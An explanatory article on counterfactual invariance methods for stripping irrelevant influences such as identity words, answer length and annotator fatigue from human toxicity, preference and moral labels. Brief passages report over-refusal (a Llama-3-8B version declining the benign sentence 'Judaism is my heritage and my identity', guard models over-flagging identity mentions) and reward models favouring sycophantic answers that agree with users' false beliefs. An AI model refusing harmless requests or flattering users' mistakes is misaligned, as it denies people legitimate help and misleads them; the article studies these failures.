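# Counterfactual invariance methods for removing irrelevant influences from human moral and preference labels

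## What counterfactual invariance asks of a model trained on human labels

Counterfactual invariance requires a machine-learning model's prediction for an item to stay the same when one chosen influence changes and everything else about the item stays fixed. The idea comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under other conditions. It matters for models that learn from human judgments because those judgments respond to more than the question asked. When people rate comments as toxic, pick the better of two chatbot answers or condemn an act as wrong, a single word, an extra paragraph or a bad mood can change their judgment. Methods that use counterfactual invariance pick one such influence, called the nuisance variable, and train the model so that this variable doesn't affect its output.

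### Three kinds of label

A label is a human judgment attached to an item in a dataset, and an annotator is a person who supplies labels, often a paid worker on an online platform. A toxicity label records whether a text is abusive. For example, an annotator reads the comment "Nobody wants your kind here" and ticks "toxic". A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator likes better. Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is surely Sydney. One answer agrees, the other gives Canberra, and the annotator picks the answer that gives Canberra.

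A moral label is a verdict on an act. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples, and researchers still use it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) quotes one example, "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat", with the question of whether this was clearly wrong. For the short scenarios in this part of the dataset, crowdworkers wrote one story in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabelled the stories, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. This filter removes cases on which people differ, but it doesn't remove influences that sway nearly everyone in the same direction.

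Such labels give a model the verdict but not the reason for it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes this point about preference labels, which don't show why an answer won, so a model can reproduce undesirable tendencies in the judgments without anyone noticing what drives them. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same problem with moral labels, accepting that a model trained on them is open to whatever prejudices the annotators share. They trained their system, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Its output matched the crowdworkers' label on 92.8 percent of examples it had not seen, but this score measures agreement with the annotators, so it would not reveal prejudices they share.

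The layout of the labeling screen can change the labels annotators give. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each annotator to one of five screen layouts. Annotators who saw both questions on one screen gave the hate-speech label in 26.8 percent of their judgments, compared with 33.5 percent for those who labeled their whole batch for hate speech before labeling it for offensive language. The share of offensive-language labels ranged from 51.6 to 59.0 percent across the layouts.

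Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of BERT language models on the labels from each layout and compared their predictions on tweets held back from training. For offensive language, predictions from the single-screen models agreed with those of the other models at 0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement, while models from the other four layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 or more. So the layout of the form affected the trained models. The evidence is mixed, however, because models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from another, and for hate speech no single layout produced models that differed from the rest in this way.

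### The definition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the requirement its formal statement. Let X be the item, for instance a text, and let f be the model, which takes the item and returns a prediction. Let Z be the nuisance variable, with possible values z, z′ and so on. X(z) then stands for the item as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed fixed. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

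f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z.

(The full definition allows exceptions that have probability zero.) Veitch and colleagues give the example of a program that scores how favourable a text is, and a text containing the phrase "tasty Mexican food". Here Z is the cuisine, z is "Mexican" and z′ is "Indian". The formula means that the review must get the same score as it would have received if the food had been Indian, and likewise for every other cuisine.

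X(z′) is the full text that the reviewer would have written under z′, which can differ from the original by more than one word. If the restaurant had been Indian, she would presumably have written about naan instead of tortillas. Nobody ever sees this text, because she reviewed only the actual restaurant. Veitch and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to check counterfactual invariance directly on ordinary data, and testers use approximations such as word swaps.

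The formula constrains only the model's predictions and does not include the true label, which Veitch and colleagues write as Y. A model that returned 0.5 for every text would therefore satisfy it. Invariance is useful only when the model also has to fit the labels, and these two aims can conflict. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, found that if every variable the model reads depends causally on the nuisance variable, then almost always the only invariant models are constant ones. Even in milder cases, the requirement excludes some useful models. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) objects that it rules out any model that depends on the nuisance variable, including models that would use it to extract more information from the rest of the item.

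Because the formula does not include Y, it also cannot distinguish edits that should change the label from edits that should not. Delphi labeled "killing a bear to save a child" okay and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong, and most people would want those two outputs to differ. A pair like this is called an asymmetric counterfactual. Invariance would be a mistake here because the two versions deserve different labels. The edit is one word, as in the restaurant review, so telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of the situations described.

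Researchers enforce invariance in three main ways. They can hide the features that the nuisance variable affects, so that the model predicts only from the rest of the item. They can train on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one item that differ only in the nuisance variable. This training often includes a pair penalty, a term that penalizes any difference between the model's two outputs. Where they have no pairs, they can add an independence penalty, which penalizes statistical dependence between the predictions and the nuisance variable. Fawkes shows that a model can satisfy this penalty without being invariant.

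### Reward models

Toxicity labels and moral labels usually train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Preference labels take a longer route. Developers first use them to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to any answer, and then use those scores to train the chatbot itself. The step from comparisons to scores generally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y to a rival answer y′ is then

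P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When two answers have equal scores, the probability that an annotator prefers either one is 50 percent. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to about 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the difference between the scores matters, adding ten points to both changes nothing, so an influence that makes an annotator like both answers more by the same amount does not affect the comparison.

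An influence that favours one answer remains in the learned scores. Suppose that annotators choose the answer that agrees with a user's false belief over the answer that corrects it in 60 percent of comparisons. The scores that fit this best put the agreeing answer ahead by the log-odds of choosing it, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The formula has no term for the annotators' reasons, so politeness, haste and a shared misconception would all produce the same gap. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that where annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry pattern, the learned score favours agreement on average exactly when the annotators' average log-odds do. Favouring agreement in a bare majority of comparisons is not enough, because a few strong preferences against it can outweigh many weak preferences for it.

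They also used publicly available reward models to score answers to prompts in which the user voices a wrong belief. In roughly 30 to 40 percent of these prompts, the answers that agreed with the user received the higher average score. Because this result measures finished reward models rather than the annotators behind them, it is consistent with the account of where the tilt comes from but cannot establish that account.

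### Influences outside the item and features inside it

Under the definition, it matters whether an influence on annotators is part of the text or case they judge. Some influences are, such as an identity word like "gay", the narrator's point of view in a moral story, or the length of an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are overrepresented among the preferred ones, so reward models come to treat length as a sign of quality. Other influences act on the annotator from outside the item, such as the screen layouts of Kern and colleagues, the order of questions, and the annotator's mood. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes instructions, cultural context and time pressure among the conditions that shape preference judgments.

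When the irrelevant feature is inside the item, X(z) and X(z′) are different texts, and the model may or may not treat them alike. When the influence is outside the item, the two texts are identical. For example, a tweet reads the same whether the annotator saw one screen or two, so every model that reads only the tweet satisfies the requirement automatically, even though the labels may be thoroughly distorted. In that case, the goal is to hold fixed the label the annotator would give across different layouts or moods, which requires changing how researchers collect or combine labels.

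Collecting more labels need not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) rewrites the Bradley-Terry formula so that an answer's score depends on the annotator's state, such as stress or fatigue. The reward model then learns from the average over all the states in which people happened to work. Suppose rested annotators choose the agreeing answer 50 percent of the time, exhausted ones choose it 70 percent of the time, and each group supplies half of the labels. The average is 60 percent, and collecting more data under the same conditions only estimates that figure more precisely. The effects of annotators' states tend to average out if the states vary at random around a stable judgment, but not if working conditions push most annotators the same way for months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have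 not measured the effect. They add that preference datasets often include timestamps but hardly ever record workload, breaks or distress, which makes the nuisance variable hard even to specify.

An influence from outside the item can create a bias toward a feature of the item. For example, tired annotators may save effort by trusting whichever answer looks more thorough, so their fatigue shows up in the labels as a preference for longer answers. An invariance method could then remove that preference without anyone knowing that fatigue caused it.

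### Who decides what is irrelevant

All of this assumes that someone has chosen Z. Researchers commonly justify the choice by calling the model's reliance on a feature a spurious correlation, which Veitch and colleagues informally describe as dependence on some aspect of the input that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Later, in a more technical discussion, they say that whether a given dependence is spurious is a "problem-specific judgement" that each analyst has to make. For example, using a film's genre to predict how favourable its review is may be reasonable for one purpose and not for another.

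Statistics has a stricter meaning for the term: a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 of them relied on causes. The commonest complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would fail on new data. In 104 papers it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 it did harm, and in 53 it was something a human would not use. (Many papers gave more than one ground.)

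Two of these grounds are much weaker when the influence is in the human labels themselves. If annotators favour long answers, new labels from similar annotators will favour them too, so the correlation between length and preference will survive the usual test on new data. One also can't object that a human would not use the feature, since the annotators did. The other two grounds, relevance and harm, require somebody to say what the task is or what counts as damage. Bell and Wang's own example concerns toxicity. Minority groups are frequent targets of abuse, so the link between mentioning them and toxicity is real and stable. Bell and Wang argue against letting a model use this link because the model would then be more likely to label innocent mentions of those groups as toxic.

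The difficulty is most visible with moral labels. Jiang and colleagues favor learning from a large collection of examples partly because it reduces the need for researchers to use their own moral judgment. Declaring a nuisance variable brings some of that judgment back. Hendrycks and colleagues liken impartiality to invariance to irrelevant features, such as a job applicant's red hair, but in their dataset the model has to learn what is irrelevant. It must distinguish reasonable from unreasonable explanations, written by crowdworkers, for treating a person differently. Counterfactual invariance instead requires researchers to specify what is irrelevant at the start.

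Counterfactual invariance requires someone to specify beforehand what is irrelevant, and how much this leaves the model to learn depends on the task. For the restaurant review, it leaves nearly everything, because knowing that the cuisine should not matter doesn't help the model decide whether "generous but cold" is praise. For a verdict on a lie or a broken promise, it is less clear how much is left, because a complete list of what does not matter would already contain a good deal of ethics.

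## Identity words in toxicity labels

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (preprint 2018, published 2019), Garg, Perot and colleagues reported that a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98, meaning nearly certain to be toxic, and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. They tried three ways of making such scores equal, including a pair penalty adapted from research on protecting models against tampered inputs. They also described pairs of sentences whose scores should not be equal, and the problems these pairs caused.

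### The word list

Garg and colleagues took their list of identity words from an earlier project at Jigsaw, an Alphabet subsidiary. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic if they considered it a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a discussion", and as non-toxic otherwise. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

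Dixon and colleagues traced the fault to the mix of comments in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. In their test set, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. At that rate, roughly 58 percent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), compared with about 12 percent of those containing "white". The annotators may have judged all of these comments correctly. Many people who wrote "gay" on a talk page were insulting someone, and the data contained too few harmless uses of the word for the model to learn the difference. By contrast, the screen layouts that Kern and colleagues tested changed the labels themselves.

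Dixon and colleagues therefore added to the training data 4,620 Wikipedia article passages that used the affected words, which they assumed were non-toxic. A check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5 percent. Their measure of how much the false-alarm rate varied between identity words fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages gave no improvement.

Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 "common identity terms" by hand and gave no criteria for including a word. (Garg and colleagues count 50.) The list covers sexuality, gender, religion, ethnicity, nationality, age and disability, with entries such as "lesbian", "Sikh", "Canadian", "millennial" and "paralyzed". Dixon and colleagues treated these words as irrelevant because they intended the model to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, not comments about men from comments about women. They therefore chose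 the nuisance variable themselves, without using the labels.

Dixon and colleagues regarded the list as a first step and hoped that later methods would not need hand-picked words. *TIDE* (2023), a later paper on detecting identity terms in text, criticises such lists as ad hoc and notes that many of the words have several meanings. "Black" can be a colour, so a program that swaps words without checking their meaning will turn "black coffee" into "Muslim coffee". Meta AI built its list from terms that people use to describe themselves, but someone still has to decide that a toxicity score should ignore those terms.

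### Three ways to make the scores equal

Garg and colleagues turned the list into a requirement on individual comments. For a comment x, let Φ(x) be the set of comments that result from replacing an identity word in x with another word from the list. A classifier f meets the requirement if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every comment x and every x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is a small tolerance. This is a word-swap approximation to counterfactual invariance, with the identity word as the nuisance variable. It goes further than the evidence of Dixon and colleagues, who had found that "gay" and "queer" turned up too often in toxic comments but that "atheist" and "feminist" did not. Under the new requirement, every word on the list has to be exchangeable with every other. "Blind" and "Jewish" are both on it, yet "He is too blind to drive" is a remark about eyesight, and "He is too Jewish to drive" is an insult.

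The simplest method, blindness, replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder before the comment reaches the classifier. Both of the opening sentences become "Some people are IDENTITY", so their scores have to be equal. However, blindness can't handle sentences that differ in more than one word, such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". The classifier may also infer the group from other words in the comment.

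Counterfactual augmentation keeps the identity words and adds copies of the comments to the training data with those words swapped, giving each copy the label of its original. If annotators marked "I am a straight man" as non-toxic, the classifier also trains on "I am a gay man" with the same label. This gives the model more evidence that the identity word doesn't matter, but training never compares the model's scores for the two comments.

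Counterfactual logit pairing does compare them. The classifier first computes a number g(x), the logit, which can take any value, and then converts it into a probability f(x) = σ(g(x)). The function σ is the one that the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn score differences into probabilities. Training looks for the classifier that minimizes

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|,

where both sums run over the training comments. The first term, J(f(x), y), is the ordinary penalty for disagreeing with the human label y. The second is the pair penalty. E stands for the average over the swapped versions x′ of the comment, though to save computing time Garg and colleagues drew one swapped version at random. The number λ sets how much unequal treatment costs compared with disagreeing with the annotators.

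For example, the two opening sentences score 0.98 and 0.02, which correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. With λ at 5, this pair adds about 39 to the total. The ordinary penalty for scoring a non-toxic comment at 0.98 is only about 3.9, so at this setting equal treatment matters far more than fitting the label. With λ at 0.05, the pair adds only about 0.4, so the labels dominate.

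### Results on listed and unlisted words

Garg and colleagues used a public set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels for training. They randomly chose 35 of the 47 single-word terms on the list to use in training and held back the other 12 to test whether the effect would carry over to new words. They measured equality mainly on comments from a different internet forum, where identity words were more common. The gap in the table below is the average difference between a comment's score and the scores of its swapped versions. It covers only comments of about ten words or fewer, because swaps in longer comments more often produce nonsense. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

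| Method | Non-toxic comments, 35 training words | Non-toxic comments, 12 held-out words | Toxic comments, 35 training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |
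| Logit pairing on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.029 |

On the training words, the strongest pair penalty cut the gap for non-toxic comments from 0.140 to 0.002. On the held-out words it cut the gap only from 0.091 to 0.076, and no other method did better. The classifier had learned to treat the 35 training words alike but very little about identity words in general, so a group whose name is missing from the list gets little of the benefit. Augmentation did little even for the training words, and on a separate set of artificial sentences it widened the gap for non-toxic examples from 0.180 to 0.226.

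None of these methods seemed to reduce accuracy. Garg and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, which stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for all methods. But this figure covers all comments, and most contain no identity word ("gay" appeared in about one in 200 of the comments Dixon and colleagues used). A classifier could get much worse at judging the few comments that do contain one without visibly changing the AUC.

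Garg and colleagues therefore looked separately at comments with identity words, counting a comment as classified toxic if it scored above 0.5. The methods that closed the gap correctly classified more of the non-toxic comments but fewer of the toxic ones. On a separate standard of fairness, which compares error rates between groups, the strongest penalty reduced the differences for non-toxic comments and increased them for toxic ones.

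### Equal scores at the wrong level

The scores for single sentences show a limit of the whole approach. In each column of the table, a different word completes the sentence "Some people are ..."

| Method | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian (held-out word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
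| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness and logit pairing each give the first two sentences equal scores, so both satisfy the requirement for this pair. But a forum that removed every comment scoring above 0.5 would delete both sentences under blindness and keep both under logit pairing. Blindness also introduced an error, because the uncorrected classifier had classified "Some people are straight" correctly.

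The requirement does not distinguish between these two outcomes, because it constrains only the difference between the scores. Preferring 0.14 to 0.61 depends on knowing that neither sentence is abusive. In training, that information can come only from the first term of the formula, which contains the human labels. Under blindness, the placeholder appears in every comment that contained a listed word, including insults, and it scored 0.54 on its own. Under logit pairing, the identity words alone scored 0.12 on average. Garg and colleagues report this difference without explaining it. A developer who checked only the gap would have rated blindness as the better method.

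The last column of the table shows that blindness made the inequality worse for two religions by hiding "Jewish" and "Muslim" while leaving "Christian", one of the held-out words, visible. Before any correction, the Muslim sentence scored 0.42 above the Christian one and the Jewish sentence 0.24 above it. Under blindness, both scored 0.45 above it.

### Pairs that should not get equal scores

Unlike the pairs above, "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" deserve different scores, because people on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult and rarely use "straight" as one. Garg and colleagues introduced the term asymmetric counterfactuals for such pairs. A classifier that must score them equally will either miss the insult or flag the harmless phrase. Garg and colleagues warn that equal scoring can harm the more vulnerable group, since abuse often relies on stereotypes about one group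 that make no sense for another. They add that the size and direction of the asymmetry depend on the task and the audience's cultural sensitivities, which makes it hard to write a general rule for generating pairs.

As a rule of thumb, they proposed applying the pair penalty only to comments that annotators had labeled non-toxic. Suppose a sentence repeats a stereotype about one of ten groups and is harmless when it names any of the other nine. If the original comment names the stereotyped group, it is toxic, and all nine swaps make it harmless. If the original names one of the other groups, it is harmless, and eight of the nine swaps keep it harmless. Pairs that start from a non-toxic comment are therefore much more likely to deserve equal scores.

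This rule uses the human toxicity label to decide where identity is irrelevant. If annotators have wrongly marked a harmless mention of gay people as toxic, the penalty will not apply to that comment, even though it is the kind of comment that needs correcting. Annotators also labeled only the original comment, not the swapped one. Garg and colleagues give the example of non-toxic comments that mention "black power", which are likely to become toxic when the swap changes the phrase to "white power". The sentence about the blind driver has the same problem. Augmentation would do worse here because it would add the "white power" comment to the training data with the label non-toxic.

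When Garg and colleagues tested the rule, it failed for another reason. The penalty applied only to non-toxic comments, yet the gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029, nearly as far as with the full penalty. They traced this to the classifier's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents words. They measured how similar the embeddings of different identity words were, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.25 in the uncorrected classifier, 0.87 under the strongest full penalty, and 0.81 when a penalty of the same strength applied only to non-toxic comments. The classifier used the same embedding for a word in every comment. Once the penalty had made the embeddings of "gay" and "straight" similar, the classifier could no longer tell the two words apart in an insult either. Garg and colleagues dropped the variant and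 called for better methods of enforcing equality on only some pairs. More recent language models represent a word differently depending on its context, so they may be better able to keep the two uses apart, but this experiment doesn't show whether they can.

Garg and colleagues also counted errors on test comments with identity words. The classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected one had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. It also caught 20 toxic comments that the uncorrected one had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual. So in about a third of the new misses, the identity word was part of what made the comment abusive, and a model that has learned to ignore the word loses that evidence. The classifier may have missed the other 56 because the identity words had been useful as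 rough statistical evidence, as the 58 percent figure for "gay" would suggest, and it had nothing to put in their place.

A complete fix would require knowing whether each swap changes the correct label. That requires knowing the correct label of the swapped comment, which is what the classifier was supposed to learn. The word list is useful only because the swap doesn't change the correct label in most harmless comments, so a crude rule is usually right.

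### Identity words in current moderation systems

Later audits found the same fault in commercial products. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw by swapping identity words in sentences (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). They used the sentence templates of Dixon and colleagues and real posts from HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the marginalized group's hate score from that of its dominant counterpart, so a negative result means that the marginalized group scored higher. The average was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". But words for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

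Hartmann and colleagues suspect the same cause as Dixon and colleagues did. Of the HateXplain posts in which they found a neutral word for a marginalized group, 85 percent were labeled hate speech. In a sample of the harmless texts that each service had flagged, neutral sentences containing an identity word made up 6 percent for Jigsaw's service, Perspective, and between 15 and 27 percent for the other four. Jigsaw had been working on this fault since the project of Dixon and colleagues, which may explain the difference, though the audit did not test that. To avoid asymmetric counterfactuals, Hartmann and colleagues used only short, simple sentences and 34 pairs of neutral words. Their results therefore depend on a prior judgment about which words are neutral and don't cover the harder cases.

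Many platforms now use guard models, language models that check text for violations of a written policy. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three of them on sentences from the web. Llama-Guard-3 flagged 21.5 percent of sentences mentioning cisgender people and 38.1 percent of those mentioning transgender people. The figures were 33.0 and 48.1 percent for MD-Judge, and 43.6 and 68.3 percent for Qwen3Guard. This is weaker evidence than a swap test, because the two groups of sentences differ in more than the identity word. A plain list of sexual vocabulary also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often (76.8 against 48.5 percent), so part of the difference may come from their other content.

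Chatbots can react to identity words too. In an example from *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a version of Llama-3-8B declined to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", on the ground that a response might seem discriminatory. Few people would defend that refusal, but other differences in treatment are harder to classify. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) kept jokes the same and swapped the identities of the teller and the listener. Language models refused jokes from privileged speakers up to 67.5 percent more often. The title calls this unfairness, which seems right for jokes that have nothing to do with identity. But the material also included jokes that disparage a group, and many people think such a joke is worse when it comes from someone with more power. On that view, the pair is an asymmetric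 counterfactual and the models were right to treat the two speakers differently.

The problem is clearest with reclaimed slurs, because the same word can be an insult in one post and express pride in another. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Each post had been judged by at least five members of the community concerned. WildGuard, a guard model built mainly for checking conversations with chatbots, flagged all the reclaimed uses and nearly all the derogatory ones. Its labels were therefore almost perfectly invariant between the two uses, which made them useless for telling the uses apart.

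Google's ShieldGemma takes its policy as part of the prompt, so Chance and Chang could change the policy without retraining the model. When they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses, which combines how many it finds with how often it is right about them, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to the general drop in violation probabilities, since the model had been flagging too many reclaimed posts. They found no improvement in its ability to distinguish the two uses, and they warn that the lower probabilities make it more likely to miss real abuse.

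## Product reviews and the limits of enforcing invariance without paired examples

Garg and colleagues created counterfactual pairs by swapping a single word, but some nuisance variables can't be changed that way. Turning an enthusiastic product review into a disappointed one requires rewriting most of it. A language model can now do this in seconds, but nobody can check whether the result is what the same reviewer would have written. Veitch and colleagues developed a method that needs no pairs. They derived a statistical pattern that an invariant model must show on ordinary data, then trained models to show it. Their main test cases were Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the nuisance variable.

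### Text that causes the label and text that the label causes

The pattern depends on how the text and the label came about. In one task, the model had to predict whether readers would vote a review helpful. Readers vote after reading the review, so the causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) has an arrow from the text to the label. Another arrow runs from sentiment to the text, though sentiment affects only some of the text. A remark that the shoes run half a size small may be the same whatever the reviewer's mood. The choice between "lovely" and "horrid" depends on sentiment but perhaps doesn't affect the votes. Other features depend on sentiment and also affect the votes. For example, Veitch and colleagues suggest that a very enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, which readers would find more helpful.

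In the other task, the model had to predict from the text whether Amazon lists the product as clothing. Here the label affects the text, since reviewers write about sleeves when the product is a shirt. This structure is called anti-causal because the model infers a cause from its effect. Sentiment again affects the text, and some phrases, such as a complaint about a scratchy collar, depend on both sentiment and category.

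Sentiment and the label can also be correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. One is confounding, where a third factor influences both. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book reviews also attract more helpful votes, positive reviews will have more votes even if readers don't care about sentiment. Another is selection, where an item's chance of entering the dataset depends on both variables. Veitch and colleagues imagine predicting ratings from film reviews, where genre is the nuisance variable and the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films attract that many reviews, while most romantic comedies do, horror films will seem better in the dataset than they are in general.

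Human labels can have either structure. Toxicity labels usually resemble the helpfulness votes, because annotators judge a comment that someone else has already written. The short scenarios in Hendrycks and colleagues' ETHICS dataset are closer to the clothing task, at least in origin, because crowdworkers wrote each one to fit an intended verdict.

### The pattern an invariant model must show

A model that is invariant to sentiment can use only the part of the text that sentiment does not affect. From this, Veitch and colleagues derived what they call the signature of invariance. As before, f(X) is the prediction, Z the nuisance variable and Y the label. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar | means "among items with the same". If f is counterfactually invariant to Z, then:

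- f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, when the label causes the text;
- f(X) ⊥ Z, when the text causes the label and there is no selection (confounding is allowed);
- f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, when the text causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association between Z and Y is purely spurious.

Here, "purely spurious" means that once the sentiment is known, the part of the text that sentiment doesn't affect contains all the text's information about the label.

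The clothing data show why the label has to be held fixed in the anti-causal case. Veitch and colleagues selected reviews so that 70 percent of the negative ones, but only 30 percent of the positive ones, were about clothing. A perfect classifier's predictions would therefore depend on sentiment overall, but only because the correct labels do. Among clothing reviews, the classifier would predict "clothing" every time, whatever the sentiment.

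For helpfulness, it would be a mistake to require a model's scores to be independent of sentiment within each label. Veitch and colleagues set a higher vote threshold for labeling a positive review helpful than for a negative one. Suppose a model scored reviews only on how informative they are, and positive and negative reviews were equally informative on average. Its scores would then be independent of sentiment overall. But among reviews labeled helpful, the positive ones would tend to score higher because they had to meet the higher threshold. That requirement would therefore penalize the model even though it ignores sentiment.

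### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Both patterns were already known in research on fair decisions, where Z is usually a protected characteristic such as sex. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of sex, so a bank satisfies it if it approves the same share of men and women. Equalized odds requires independence given the label, so the bank must approve men and women at equal rates among those who would repay, and also among those who would not. Counterfactual invariance to sex is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had their sex been different. The theorem therefore implies that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity in some causal structures and equalized odds in others. Veitch and colleagues suggest using the causal structure to choose between the two standards, but leave open whether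 this is ethically sound.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extended the result to biased labels. Its example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, trained on a label that records only reported and prosecuted crimes. Suppose race affects reporting and prosecution, for instance through police bias, but not whether a person commits a crime. Under these and some further assumptions, the model is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity.

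This conclusion depends on an assumption about what the correct labels would look like without the bias. The labels can't be used to confirm that race has no effect on offending, because the bias has distorted them. Anthis and Veitch also found no simple conditions under which the invariant model that best predicts such labels would also best predict the true outcome, which the data do not contain.

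The method also doesn't define the counterfactual. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for Bob, a Black defendant, to have been white. He might have had white parents but grown up in the same neighborhood, or he might have grown up somewhere else with different schooling. With an independence penalty, researchers don't have to write out Bob's alternative life, but they still have to decide which parts of it would differ because of his race.

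### The independence penalty

To enforce the signature, Veitch and colleagues penalized the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let s and s′ be the scores of two randomly drawn negative reviews, and t and t′ those of two randomly drawn positive reviews. Let k(a, b) measure how similar two scores are, from 1 for identical scores down towards 0 for distant ones. Then

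MMD² = E k(s, s′) + E k(t, t′) − 2 E k(s, t),

where E stands for the average over random draws. The formula compares similarity within each group with similarity between the groups. With the Gaussian similarity function that Veitch and colleagues used, the result is zero only if both groups have exactly the same distribution of scores.

For example, suppose scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a similarity of 0.28. If every negative review scores 0.9 and every positive review scores 0.1, then MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.28, or 1.44. If half of each group scores 0.9 and the other half 0.1, MMD² is zero.

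The two versions of the penalty are

- marginal penalty = MMD between f(X) for Z = 0 and f(X) for Z = 1;
- conditional penalty = the same quantity calculated separately for the items with Y = 0 and those with Y = 1, then added together.

Training adds λ times one of these penalties to the ordinary prediction error, as with Garg and colleagues' pair penalty. The marginal penalty pushes the model towards demographic parity, and the conditional penalty pushes it towards equalized odds.

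### Results on Amazon reviews

To test whether the penalty produced invariance, Veitch and colleagues needed counterfactual pairs. In one experiment they created an artificial nuisance variable. For each review, a coin toss decided which of two meaningless suffixes to add to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". The label was whether the review gave four or five stars. They then selected reviews so that the suffix was correlated with the label. The counterfactual version of each review is known exactly, because it is the same review with the other suffix.

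They treated these data as anti-causal, since reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the conditional penalty was the one that matched the causal structure. With that penalty, swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label in only 1.4 percent of reviews, compared with 2.8 percent at best with the marginal penalty. A strong enough marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy was then very low.

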